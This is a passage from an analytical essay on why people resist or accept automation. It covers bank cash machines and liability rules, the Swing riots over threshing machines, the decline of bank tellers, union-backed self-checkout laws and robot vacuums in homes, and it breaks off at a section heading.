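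Citibank already handled 80 percent of its retail transactions electronically in 1995 and had no plans to limit or charge for teller visits, according to American Banker's *Trying to Strike Happy Pricing Balance*. First Chicago reached the same figure a year later, with a teller fee and a great deal of bad publicity. Citibank's customers did not need a penalty to switch, although the bank had a long head start with its machines and the two banks may have counted differently.

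Isaac compared First Chicago's fee to the lower price that petrol stations charge for self-service. The economics are similar, but drivers see a discount for doing the work, whereas First Chicago's customers saw a charge for speaking to someone. The experiment by Trampe and colleagues fits this contrast. Rewarding customers for using the online service worked better than punishing them for staying with the old one, and punishing them provoked about as much reactance as forcing them to switch.

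### When people wanted more access to the machines

Some disputes about cash machines had little to do with automation. The best known are about surcharges, which a machine's owner charges people who bank elsewhere. Consumer advocates argued that cash machine fees were excessive and fell hardest on vulnerable customers. First Chicago had criticised surcharges, but about two years after introducing the teller fee, it began charging other banks' customers $1 at its 710 Chicago machines, according to BankersOnline's *Hold-out Bank Now Charging ATM Fee*. By 2019, the average American who used another bank's machine paid $4.72 in combined fees. People who complain about such fees want the machines to be cheaper to use, and would hardly be satisfied if banks removed them.

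Blind customers had a stronger complaint, because they couldn't use many of the machines at all. Citibank's machines had touch screens that gave no tactile or spoken guidance. Two blind customers and the California Council of the Blind wrote to the bank alleging unequal access, then negotiated instead of suing. Under the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Citibank National Talking ATM Agreement* (2001), Citibank promised at least one talking machine at every US branch location by 30 September 2002. The machines had to give spoken instructions through an earphone, let users correct their entries and offer blind customers as much privacy as sighted customers had. The promise covered about 370 locations, according to American Banker's *Citi Promises to Install Talking ATMs Nationwide*. The National Federation of the Blind, which had pressed other banks through lawsuits, welcomed the commitment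 but would have preferred real keys to touch screens.

These customers could ask a teller for help, but a teller couldn't give them cash at midnight, and asking one meant telling another person about their money. Offering help from a person does not make up for shutting people out of a machine that everyone else can use.

### What a human alternative has to offer

The cash machine cases support the hypothesis that, for a given machine and task, people resist less if anyone can get the same service from a person at no extra charge and without a much longer wait or journey. Citibank's 1983 rule violated these conditions by denying many customers a teller, and First Chicago did so by charging them for one. The condition about waiting is based mainly on self-checkout, where a long queue for the cashier can leave customers with little real choice.

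Keeping a person available might reduce resistance for two reasons. Customers may value being able to choose, even if they nearly always choose the machine. Or they may want a person's help when the machine goes wrong, as Citibank's customers did when they asked about incorrect balances. If help is what matters, a company could replace most of its clerks with a small help desk and meet little opposition. The railway experiment suggests that this can work. It may not always work, because many shoppers object to self-checkout even with an attendant nearby. However, those attendants also watch for theft, which makes their help less welcome.

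The hypothesis predicts that people will resist a machine more if a company takes away the option of using a person or starts charging for it. It would be wrong if companies could regularly do either without more opposition than they met when they first installed the machines. The hypothesis does not imply that people will accept a machine only if they can use a person instead, since drivers in most places have no attendant to fill the tank and seldom protest.

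### How the alternative can disappear

A serious objection is that the choice of using a teller may not last. A teller window costs about the same to staff whether it is busy or quiet. Suppose it costs $200 a day and serves 200 people, or $1 each. If 180 of them switch to machines, the cost rises to $10 for each of the remaining 20. The bank then has good reason to shorten the window's hours or close the branch, so each customer who freely chooses the machine makes it a little harder for the others to keep using a teller.

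In 2017, Marketplace visited a Chase branch in Manhattan where customers met a row of machines at the entrance, while the teller windows were around a corner and sometimes behind a remote-controlled curtain. American banks had cut more than 100,000 teller jobs in the previous decade. Smithsonian magazine described banks' plans to reduce their branches and have their machines do more. Some of those machines could connect a customer to a teller by video, which keeps a person available but is little use to someone who struggles with the screen.

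The decline was slow, however. Consultants told American Banker that customers "did not stop using teller lines" when they took up cash machines (*Citi, Combating Too-Frequent ATM Visits, Hikes Minimum Withdrawal*). When Bank One abolished the teller fee in 2002, 35 years after the Enfield machine, it was also planning 30 new branches in the Chicago area because its rivals were building theirs. The larger losses came with mobile banking. Customers therefore had decades to get used to the machines while tellers were still easy to find, and it's unclear whether the machines would have won the same acceptance if branches had closed within five years.

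When a branch closes, the people who lose most are those who never switched to cash machines, perhaps because they can't use them or have a problem the machines can't handle. By then there may be too few of them to cause the kind of outcry Citibank faced in 1983.

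## Who pays when the machine makes a mistake

A bank customer with a wrong balance needs someone to complain to and a way to get the money back. The customer often has no evidence of the mistake, while the bank has a computer record showing that someone used the right card and PIN. A liability rule determines who bears the loss and who must prove what. In the 1980s, the United States and Britain had similar cash machines but nearly opposite rules, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the rule affects people's reactions.

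### The American rule

In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), Dorothy Judd sued to recover $800 that she said the bank had wrongly taken from her account. The bank's printouts showed withdrawals on two afternoons. Judd had a letter from her employer saying she was at work both times, and she testified that she had never told anyone her PIN or written it down. Judge John Marmarellis asked "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" He refused to rule that a credible witness contradicted by a machine must always lose, which would have been "an unmeetable burden of proof". The bank's own witness had described malfunctions in the system, and Judd got her money back.

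Marmarellis wrote that he looked forward to legislation on the problem, but Congress had passed it two years earlier, as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, which contains this part of the Act, requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed withdrawal. If it can't, the customer normally loses $50 at most. The limit rises to $500 if the bank shows that the customer could have prevented the loss by reporting a missing card within two business days. Customers can lose more if they take over 60 days to report an unauthorised withdrawal that appears on their statement.

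Regulation E, the federal rules that implement the Act, adds deadlines. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can usually take up to 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed money to the customer's account in the meantime, holding back no more than $50. The customer can then use that money while the bank investigates.

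Two other cases against Citibank show what the Act could change. Thieves in New York stood at a telephone between two cash machines and pretended to talk to customer service. They watched a customer type in a PIN, asked the customer to try the card in the other machine, and used the PIN there to take money. One victim lost $400 this way in August 1981, and Judge Mara Thorpe awarded him the full amount under the Act. The bank knew about the trick, but its small warning signs didn't explain the danger.

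Judge Alan LeVine did not apply the Act to a similar dispute from March 1981, in which a customer named Feldman lost $200 when someone made a withdrawal 37 seconds after he had used the neighbouring machine. LeVine inferred that Feldman had unwittingly let a thief use the account, and ruled for the bank. Feldman had hurt his own case by insisting that he was alone. But on Thorpe's reading of the Act, LeVine's finding that a thief had tricked Feldman should have helped Feldman's case.

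One objection to the American rule is that customers will lie. In *Porter v. Citibank, N. A.* (Lehner, 1984), a customer said the bank had charged him for $500 that its machines never dispensed. Bank staff admitted that the machines were out of balance once or twice a week, though never by more than $100. The judge believed the customer and noted that courts deal with the risk of fraudulent claims in many areas of law.

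### The British denial

British customers already had a rule like the American one, but it covered cheques and not cash machines. According to Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, a bank that pays a forged cheque must bear the loss however good the forgery is, a principle Parliament wrote into law in 1882. Banks could set different terms for cash machines in their contracts. In October 1988, an MP asked the minister responsible whether he planned to shift the burden of proof to the banks. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the minister said no. He considered liability a matter for agreements between banks and their customers, though he was also waiting for a committee to report.

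*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how banks responded to customers who reported "phantom withdrawals", withdrawals they had not made. Banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. The banks maintained that nobody could take money from an account without the customer's card and PIN. They also noted that most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, and blamed customers' carelessness. Anderson replied that thefts by local branch staff would produce the same pattern. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect its staff to steal cards and PINs about twice every working day.

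Outsiders could do it too. Arthur (2005), in *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, describes how Andrew Stone, a convicted fraudster, replaced the account number on his own card's magnetic stripe with his wife's and found that he could withdraw her money using his own PIN. His bank had not tied the encrypted PIN on the card to the account number, so the machine could check the PIN against the card but could not detect that the account number had been changed. A victim of this method could lose money without losing the card or telling anyone the PIN.

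In 1992, customers brought a group action against the banks and building societies over disputed withdrawals. The Independent's *Legal action against banks* reported that one firm of solicitors was dealing with more than 1,100 account holders and over £1 million in claims, or roughly £900 each. The group later grew to about 2,000. Arthur reports that the banks wanted to split the action into separate small claims, which would have left each customer to challenge a bank's computer system alone.

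In April 1993, the banks changed their rules so that customers would bear only the first £50 of a disputed withdrawal. Arthur thinks this effectively ended the group action. The following month, the banks' solicitors admitted in court that their systems were not infallible. In *ATMs*, the customers' barrister, Alistair Kelman, adds that the banks formally accepted the burden of proof and conceded that a computer entry showing the use of a card and PIN didn't prove that the customer had authorised the withdrawal. If Kelman's account of his own success is accurate, these concessions brought Britain close to the American position.

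They did not help John Munden, a police constable who came home from holiday to an empty account and complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception. Anderson, who advised the defence, reports in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that the bank changed its software as often as twice a week and had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The manager who gave technical evidence had written the system twenty years earlier. The court nevertheless convicted Munden in February 1994, nine months after the banks' admissions. A higher court overturned the conviction after the bank refused to give evidence about its computers to the defence.

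### How often the machines were wrong

Anderson's 1993 paper reports that in June 1992 a Treasury minister said errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the litigation, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000 and finally 1 in 34,000, about 44 times the original rate. Anderson guessed that the true rate was higher still, about 1 in 10,000, because branch staff turned complainants away and many people would not notice a single wrong debit.

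He then estimated that about one customer in four would have a problem at some time in their life. Someone who uses a cash machine once a week for 50 years makes 2,600 transactions. At 1 error in 10,000, that gives an average of 0.26 errors per customer, or about one error for every four customers. Some customers would have more than one error, so the share who have any is slightly lower. The chance of avoiding an error every time is 0.9999 to the power of 2,600, or about 0.77, which leaves a 23 percent chance of at least one error.

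| Error rate | Errors per day in Britain | Chance of at least one in 2,600 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 million | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 250,000 | 12 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 34,000 | 88 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 23% |

The last row depends on a guess by an expert working for the customers, and the calculation assumes that errors occur at random. If they were concentrated at a few badly run banks, fewer people would have had a problem, but some would have had several. The row above it is harder to dismiss because it uses the banks' own figure, which they had a strong incentive to keep low. Even at 1 in 34,000, about one customer in 14 would eventually have a withdrawal go wrong, and a bank that insisted its system was infallible would tell each of them that they were at fault.

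### What the bank has reason to do

The argument for making banks pay for errors is that banks can reduce them. Thorpe gave this reason in the telephone case, writing that the bank "has the ability to tighten its security characteristics". A bank that has to refund every withdrawal it can't explain saves money by preventing theft and by keeping records that will settle disputes. According to Anderson, US banks in high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles put cameras in their machines for this purpose.

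British banks could reject a complaint without finding out what had happened. Anderson argued that this left them with no central record of complaints that might have revealed a pattern of fraud. It also encouraged dishonest staff to steal, since they knew the bank would probably blame the customer.

Although American banks were liable, they spent less on security than British banks, the opposite of what Anderson expected. British banks generally used hardware security modules, locked devices that check PINs without revealing them to the bank's programmers, while most US banks just encrypted PINs in software. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the modules largely so that they could point to them when fighting claims. American banks had to pay anyway, so a device was worth buying only if it prevented enough losses. He gives no error rate for the United States, so his evidence cannot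 show that American machines made fewer mistakes.

An American customer who thought cash machines were unreliable could still use one if they trusted that errors would be refunded, because an error reported promptly would usually cost them at most $50 and some trouble. A British customer had to trust the machine itself, or accept a small chance of losing a few hundred pounds and being called a liar.

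British bankers predicted that paying customers' claims would bring an avalanche of false ones. Anderson cites an estimate that false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. That equals 75 claims of $200, the most a Citibank machine would dispense at one time in 1981. The estimate can't be exact, because banks can't tell a successful lie from an honest complaint. But the true cost would have to be far higher to seriously burden a large bank.

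### Why British customers kept using the machines

British customers did not go back to the tellers in large numbers, which suggests that liability rules don't strongly affect whether people use a machine. In the middle of the dispute, Britain's machines were handling about three million transactions a day, or around a billion a year. At the banks' own error rate, around 30,000 of those went wrong each year, but only about 2,000 people joined the group action.

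One explanation is that the average risk was tiny. Munden's disputed withdrawals averaged £77. If a typical error cost that much and happened once in 10,000 transactions, a customer who never got a refund would lose less than a penny per withdrawal on average. Few people would queue for a teller to avoid that loss. Bohm and colleagues add that daily withdrawal limits kept the disputed sums down, which may be why so few people challenged the liability rule. Most customers also had no reason to learn the rule until something went wrong.

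The British rule therefore produced lawsuits and distrust of the banks, but no mass refusal to use the machines. The group action counts as a backlash, since it was organised and costly to the banks, but the claimants wanted their money back, not an end to cash machines. Comparing two countries also leaves other explanations open, such as a possible difference in how readily British and American customers sued. On this evidence, a liability rule predicts what happens after an error better than it predicts whether people will use a machine. It could matter more where one mistake can do much greater harm, as when a driverless car crashes or an AI agent commits its user to a large purchase.

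### How British law changed

Bohm and colleagues explain that the £50 limit of 1993 typically didn't protect customers who had been "grossly negligent", a term the banks defined for themselves. Banks tended to assume that any unexplained withdrawal must have involved the customer's own card and PIN. They therefore concluded that the customer had been either dishonest or grossly negligent, and that the limit did not apply. According to Hansard (1994), a Treasury minister told Parliament on 3 February, five days before Munden's trial resumed, that the banking code and the ombudsman were adequate for such disputes.

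Even when the bank accepted the burden of proof, a customer could lose. Alain Job sued Halifax over eight withdrawals made in 2006, totalling £2,100. The bank had destroyed his card and an electronic code that would have shown whether the cash machine had read the card's chip or its magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy. In 2009 the judge accepted the bank's remaining logs and ordered Job to pay £15,000 towards its costs. Kelman concedes that Job was not an ideal witness, because he had gone through nine cards in six years and admitted hiding one under a barbecue in his garden. But the bank had met the burden of proof largely with its own records.

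New regulations under a European directive took effect later that year, and *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* replaced them when the directive changed. Now, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card and PIN is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove authorisation or gross negligence. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must also give the customer supporting evidence. Because of the word "necessarily", a court can still find the record convincing in a particular case, but a bank can no longer treat it as automatically settling the dispute.

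American courts disagree about whether the 1978 Act covers consumer wire transfers. New York's attorney general sued Citibank for allegedly failing to protect customers from wire fraud and refusing to refund them. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files coalition amicus brief to urge N.Y. District Court to dismiss* (2025) reports that a federal court allowed part of the case to continue in January 2025. Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* reports that a California court has since held that the Act doesn't cover these transfers at all. An American may therefore have strong protection if a thief takes money through a cash machine, but much less if the thief takes it by wire.

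## Job loss and organised workers

A worker replaced by a machine can lose a livelihood, far more than the few hundred pounds a customer can lose when a withdrawal goes wrong. Workers have burned farms and smashed machines in response to this threat. But whole occupations have also shrunk with little protest, so the number of jobs at stake can't fully explain why workers resist.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

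In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half their winter income from threshing, beating harvested grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain, and a water-driven one about ten times as much. Farmers bought more of these machines after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties. They became known as the Swing riots, after the imaginary Captain Swing whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. There were more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

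Historians had also blamed the riots on other causes, including a poor harvest and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to isolate the effect of the machines. They located machines by searching nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, and added those listed in agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one.

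This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared a riot may have put off buying a machine, which would hide some of its effect. Some other feature of a parish may also have encouraged both machines and riots, which would exaggerate the effect. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by using differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so some parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. After allowing for differences such as population density, a parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, each extra machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4, extra riots.

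The exact figure is uncertain because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and each real machine caused about 0.7 riots. Even with this adjustment, the estimate attributes more riots to the machines than took place. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at 6.4 riots each implies 0.4 riots, but it had only 0.31. The margin of error is roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine, so the true effect may well be towards the lower end.

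The method would also fail if heavy soil kept parishes calm in some other way. Caprettini and Voth found that soil was unrelated to population density, occupations, spending on poor relief or earlier riots. These results are reassuring, but riots were so rare before 1830 that the check on earlier riots could easily miss a difference. It seems safe to conclude that the machines caused a good deal of the rioting, though any estimate of how much is much less certain.

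The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had something to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link was only a third as strong, presumably because a labourer who lost the winter's threshing could move to a town and find a job. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. The soil method doesn't work well on half the parishes at a time, so these results come from simple comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. Parishes near towns may also have differed in other ways.

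### Honey on the keypads

Tellers also sabotaged some early cash machines, according to Tom Harper, who founded the ATM Industry Association. He told Marketplace that technicians at Barclays kept finding the keypads sticky because tellers had been sneaking outside and smearing them with honey, which he attributed to "a great fear of automation". This account comes from a trade association's founder about half a century later, and it does not establish how many tellers took part. The sabotage cost the bank little and led to no lasting movement.

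For decades, tellers had little to protest about. Bessen (2015) gave the best-known explanation in *Tellers, toil and technology*. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent.

On Bessen's figures, a bank with 100 urban branches and 20 tellers in each would have had 2,000 tellers in 1988. By 2004 it would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers each, or 1,859 in total. It would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep every job, but it had only 43 percent more. The figures therefore imply a small loss in the cities, although teller employment as a whole did not fall. Bessen's main point still holds, since a 35 percent cut in each branch reduced the bank's urban tellers by only 7 percent.

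Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes the economist David Autor, who noted that deregulation, as well as cash machines, encouraged banks to open new branches. Some of the new teller jobs would probably have appeared without the machines. Tellers also came to spend less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

### Why the later decline drew little protest

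Teller employment did eventually fall sharply. Oks reports that the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of about half in twelve years. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent, with more than 340,000 jobs left. The two counts are hard to compare because Oks's figures cover only full-time jobs.

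Oks blames the smartphone for the loss of teller jobs. Cash machines took over some of what tellers did in a branch, whereas banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all. The timing fits, since cash machines were common long before the decline began. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). But the timing doesn't show how much of the loss the smartphone caused. Marketplace attributed the lost jobs partly to newer cash machines, and customers could bank on a computer before they had an app.

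Whatever its cause, this loss was larger than any in the cash machine's early years, yet it produced no campaign to save the teller. One likely reason is that it happened slowly. Oks's figures imply a fall of just under 6 percent a year, which is less than one job a year in a branch with 13 tellers. Tellers move on far more often than that. Kiernan found that 64 percent win a promotion within three years, although many only become senior tellers. A bank can therefore shrink its staff through attrition, by not replacing some of the people who leave. Advertisements for teller jobs have fallen by almost two-thirds, much more than the number of tellers, as one would expect if banks relied heavily on attrition.

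Attrition leaves few people with a grievance. The teller who left for a better job has lost nothing, and the remaining tellers keep their jobs, perhaps with more work. The main loser is someone who would have become a teller, but that person probably doesn't know it and has no colleagues to complain with. The threshing machine, in contrast, took much of the winter's income from labourers who still lived in the village. Caprettini and Voth draw a similar contrast between the Swing riots and recent automation, which has typically affected a smaller part of the workforce more gradually.

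American tellers also had no strong union to object to automation. People's World's *First time ever* described a campaign at Santander as the first attempt by US bank tellers to form a union. Bank workers who did organise often had other complaints. The Nation reported on a petition to the head of Wells Fargo about sales quotas and pressure to sell customers products they didn't need. Some workers did object to automation. The Financial Brand's *BofA Employees Picket Video Teller Technology* reported that Bank of America employees picketed against machines that connect customers to a teller by video, and that the bank replied that it was not cutting jobs.

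A lack of unions can't fully explain why bank workers didn't fight the cash machine, because those in parts of Europe were highly organised. Oks notes that strikes kept Irish banks closed 10 percent of the time between 1966 and 1976. Unions like these could have fought the machine, and unrest among bank staff was one reason European banks wanted to automate. A union probably won't fight a machine while its members' jobs are secure, and most tellers' jobs were secure until much later.

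### How a union turned annoyance into law

American grocery workers have a large union, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW). Its campaign has led to most of the laws on self-checkout.

| Place | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Proposed in 2019, never reached the ballot | No more than two machines per store |
| California | Bill failed in 2024 | One employee for every two machines |
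| Long Beach, California | In force since September 2025 | One attendant for every three machines, and at least one staffed lane |
| Costa Mesa, California | In force since April 2026 | Same as Long Beach |
| Santa Ana, California | In force since June 2026 | Same as Long Beach |
| Rhode Island | Signed on 18 June 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | One staffed lane for every three machines in use |
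| San Francisco | Proposed in October 2026 | One cashier for every three machines |

The first two proposals were mainly about jobs. According to Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence* (2026), the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, wanted to stop stores from relying on self-checkout instead of employees. Supporters of the California bill argued that the machines reduced the need for staff and undermined good jobs, though they also mentioned security. Neither proposal became law.

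In Long Beach, the union made arguments about theft, safety and service that shoppers could accept even if they had never thought about cashiers' jobs. The council asked for a report on possible rules in April 2025, and the campaign's slogan was "Safe Stores are Staffed Stores". Derek Smith of UFCW Local 324, the branch that sponsored the ordinance, told LAist that some workers were watching five or six machines at once, and that this created an opportunity for theft and frustrated customers who needed help. The union's announcement of the council's vote, *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation to Pass Safe Stores* (2025), added that vulnerable shoppers faced long waits because there were too few people to help them.

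The city also had a legal reason to talk about safety. Under California's constitution, a city can regulate private businesses to protect public health, safety and welfare, but it must show a reasonable factual connection between the rule and that goal. The city manager, Modica (2025), explained this to the council in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*. He expected the California Grocers Association to sue, since it had filed at least seven challenges to local rules on extra pay for grocery workers during the pandemic.

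Modica's staff looked for local evidence and found hardly any. Police records did not separate thefts at self-checkout from other shoplifting. Reported shoplifting rose sharply from 2023 to 2024, but fell from 819 cases in early 2024 to 753 in early 2025. Modica warned that the fall might only mean stores were reporting fewer thefts.

Supporters had also told the city that self-checkout accounts for nearly half of all malicious losses in retail. This looks like a misstatement of Beck's survey, in which retailers attributed 48 percent of their self-checkout losses to malice, a very different claim. Better evidence, including the Hopkins study, shows that self-checkout increases losses. It doesn't show that theft at self-checkout was a growing problem in Long Beach, but the council passed the ordinance anyway.

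The union had already won much of what it wanted by bargaining. According to an article posted by UFCW Local 99, the ordinance largely copied restrictions in contracts that the UFCW had agreed with several chains in 2025, including stores owned by Albertsons and Kroger. The union has reason to want a city law as well, because a law also binds chains that have no union and protects union stores from being undercut by them.

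### What Rhode Island requires

The main rule of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires a grocery store to keep one "manual checkout station" open for every three self-checkouts in use, with an employee there to scan, bag and take payment. Pluribus News' *Rhode Island is first state to cap self-checkout lanes at grocery stores* correctly describes this as one staffed lane for every three self-checkouts. UFCW (2026) and the trade publication Payments Dive instead describe it as one worker for every three.

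A store running twelve self-checkout machines in Long Beach needs four attendants but only one staffed lane. The same store in Rhode Island will need four staffed lanes, at least one of them accessible to disabled customers. Rhode Island's law sets no minimum number of attendants, though an employee watching the machines can't have other duties at the same time. Rhode Island's rule is therefore better for shoppers who want a cashier, since four lanes should mean a much shorter queue than one, while Long Beach's is better for the attendants.

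Rhode Island's law is also more lenient on stores in some ways. The ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. or during severe weather, and a first violation brings only a written warning. After that, the daily fine equals four hours of the highest wage the store pays its hourly clerks, up to $500. Staffing one extra lane from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. takes twelve hours of wages, so a store could save money by paying the fine, but only briefly. A store that still breaks the rule 30 days after a notice also violates the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

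The sponsors and the union again appealed to shoppers as well as workers. Pluribus News presented the law as a way to get more help to older people. UFCW called it a win for consumers and workers, and said it would recover millions in tax revenue. The union's part was public, since Governor Dan McKee held the ceremonial signing at the offices of its Rhode Island branch.

### Closed lanes in Long Beach

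Many stores, including all four Vons supermarkets and an Albertsons, closed their self-checkout lanes when the Long Beach ordinance took effect. Vons told customers on signs that the ordinance had left the store "unable to operate" the lanes, according to the Long Beach Post. This was misleading, because Vons could have kept them open by providing enough attendants, as the rival chain Ralphs initially did.

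Closing the machines may still have been a sensible business decision. In the earlier example, a store with six machines and one attendant saved two cashiers' wages, $27.16 an hour, and lost an extra $13.50 of stock an hour. Under the Long Beach ratio, the store would need a second attendant and would save only one wage, $13.58 an hour. After the stock losses, it would be 8 cents an hour better off, before paying for the machines. A second attendant might prevent some of the losses, but the store would need to be fairly confident of that to keep the machines running.

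The closures spread. In August 2026 the city published a survey of managers and company representatives covering 13 stores (summarised in Donegan, 2026, *Monday Morning Coffee*). Ten stores had closed their self-checkout lanes completely, and the other three had restricted them. Respondents reported longer queues and complained about the 15-item limit, which is awkward to apply when the till lists fruit and bottle deposits separately. They also complained about a ban on selling certain locked-up goods through the machines. They worried about lawsuits, since the ordinance lets people sue over violations, and some said the rules would affect decisions about opening new stores in the city.

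Union representatives told the city that the ordinance had lightened their members' work, improved service and made stores safer. Both sides have an obvious interest in their answers, and the survey measured only the closures and otherwise recorded opinions. There are no published figures yet for the effect on theft, waiting times or the number of cashiers. According to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026), the council there plans to review its own ordinance in 2027, and that review may produce better evidence.

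The Long Beach ordinance has made shoppers who prefer a cashier more likely to find one, but partly by removing self-checkout machines that most people buying a sandwich would probably have used. If The Grocer's British survey is any guide, this second group is large. Grocers can also now blame the law for the queues.

### When a union makes the difference

The cashiers' union probably explains why cashiers won laws and bank tellers didn't. The speed of job loss doesn't explain the difference, because grocers can cut cashiers by attrition as easily as banks can cut tellers. When a cashier leaves and the store installs a machine instead, no individual has a strong reason to protest, but the union loses a member and that member's dues. It can add up losses that are too scattered for anyone else to notice. It also has lawyers, staff and friendly politicians, and can try again several years after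 a defeat.

Shoppers could not easily have done this for themselves. Many find self-checkout irritating, but few would spend an evening at a council meeting about it. In Long Beach, 16 people spoke for the proposal in person and 7 spoke against it, while 5 written comments supported it and 8 opposed it. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with a campaign that was good at getting its supporters to attend.

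Theft, safety and help for older shoppers gave politicians a reason to act beyond protecting union jobs. Earlier proposals that focused on jobs failed, but they were also stricter, so the broader argument may not have made the difference. Oregon's would have allowed only two machines in a store, and California's required an attendant for every two. A city council is also easier to persuade than a state legislature, at least where unions are strong. The broader argument doesn't guarantee success, since similar bills in Connecticut and Washington died in 2026.

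The Swing rioters mounted a backlash without a national union. Their loss was so large and so local that neighbours could organise themselves. An existing organisation seems to matter much more where losses are smaller or more spread out, as they were for cashiers and tellers. Organised labour is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether opposition turns into law, but only when the union's members expect to lose work. It is a poor predictor of what customers think of the machine. Drivers' unions have also opposed robotaxis, but the public has its own worries about road safety.

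## Robot vacuums, ownership and privacy at home

A robot vacuum threatens few people's wages, because it mostly takes over a chore that someone in the household did unpaid. The buyer decides when it runs, sees what it gets wrong and can switch it off, whereas a shopper can't switch off a self-checkout or the cameras above it. If the vacuum chews up a phone cable, the loss is small and falls on the buyer.

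This helps explain why robot vacuums, which move through bedrooms and now often carry cameras, entered millions of homes with almost no public dispute. It explains less well why people kept them after several incidents in which strangers saw, or could have seen, inside their homes.

### What households did with their robots

Forlizzi and DiSalvo published the first well-known study of robot vacuums at home in 2006, based on visits and interviews in 14 American households with a Roomba. People cleaned more often, and the layout of the home strongly affected how useful the robot was. Forlizzi later compared the Roomba with a light stick vacuum. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the two cleaned about equally well, but only the Roomba changed anyone's routine. One couple in their eighties bought a second Roomba for their upper floor.

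Some owners grew very fond of the machine. For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 owners by telephone or email. Twenty-one had named their robot, and three listed it as a member of the family. Twenty-seven had altered their homes to suit it, mostly by moving cables or furniture, though one had bought a refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. Most owners spent about 15 minutes cleaning the robot almost every time they used it. They complained about this but preferred it to vacuuming. The researchers deliberately recruited enthusiasts from an online Roomba forum, so these results are evidence of how attached people can become, but weak evidence about the typical owner.

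Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) studied a more ordinary group in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, giving Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and making 149 visits over six months. Within two weeks, 13 households had named the robot and 19 were talking to it. By the sixth month, the number talking to it had fallen to 12. Everyone had expected to run it throughout the home, but many used it only in the busiest rooms. The robots broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture, and most people moved things out of the way in response.

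Not everyone thought this was worth the trouble. One man stopped after a few tries because he had to clear the floor each time. Another household liked the cleaning but gave up after five months of technical failures. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), a paper on the methods of the same study, describes a household that had done ten different things with its Roomba by the two-week visit and was doing none of them by the end. Neither paper gives how many households were still using the robot after six months.

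In a small Swiss study, *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households and followed them for six months. Three households made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally but would not have bought one, and two stopped using it completely. All nine had volunteered because the idea interested them, so adoption might have been lower in a random group. The households that stopped had begun with the highest expectations, averaging 5.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 among those that adopted it, though groups this small could easily differ by chance. Still, many participants expected the robot to clean better and faster than an ordinary vacuum, which it couldn't do.

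### Why a disappointing robot causes no protest

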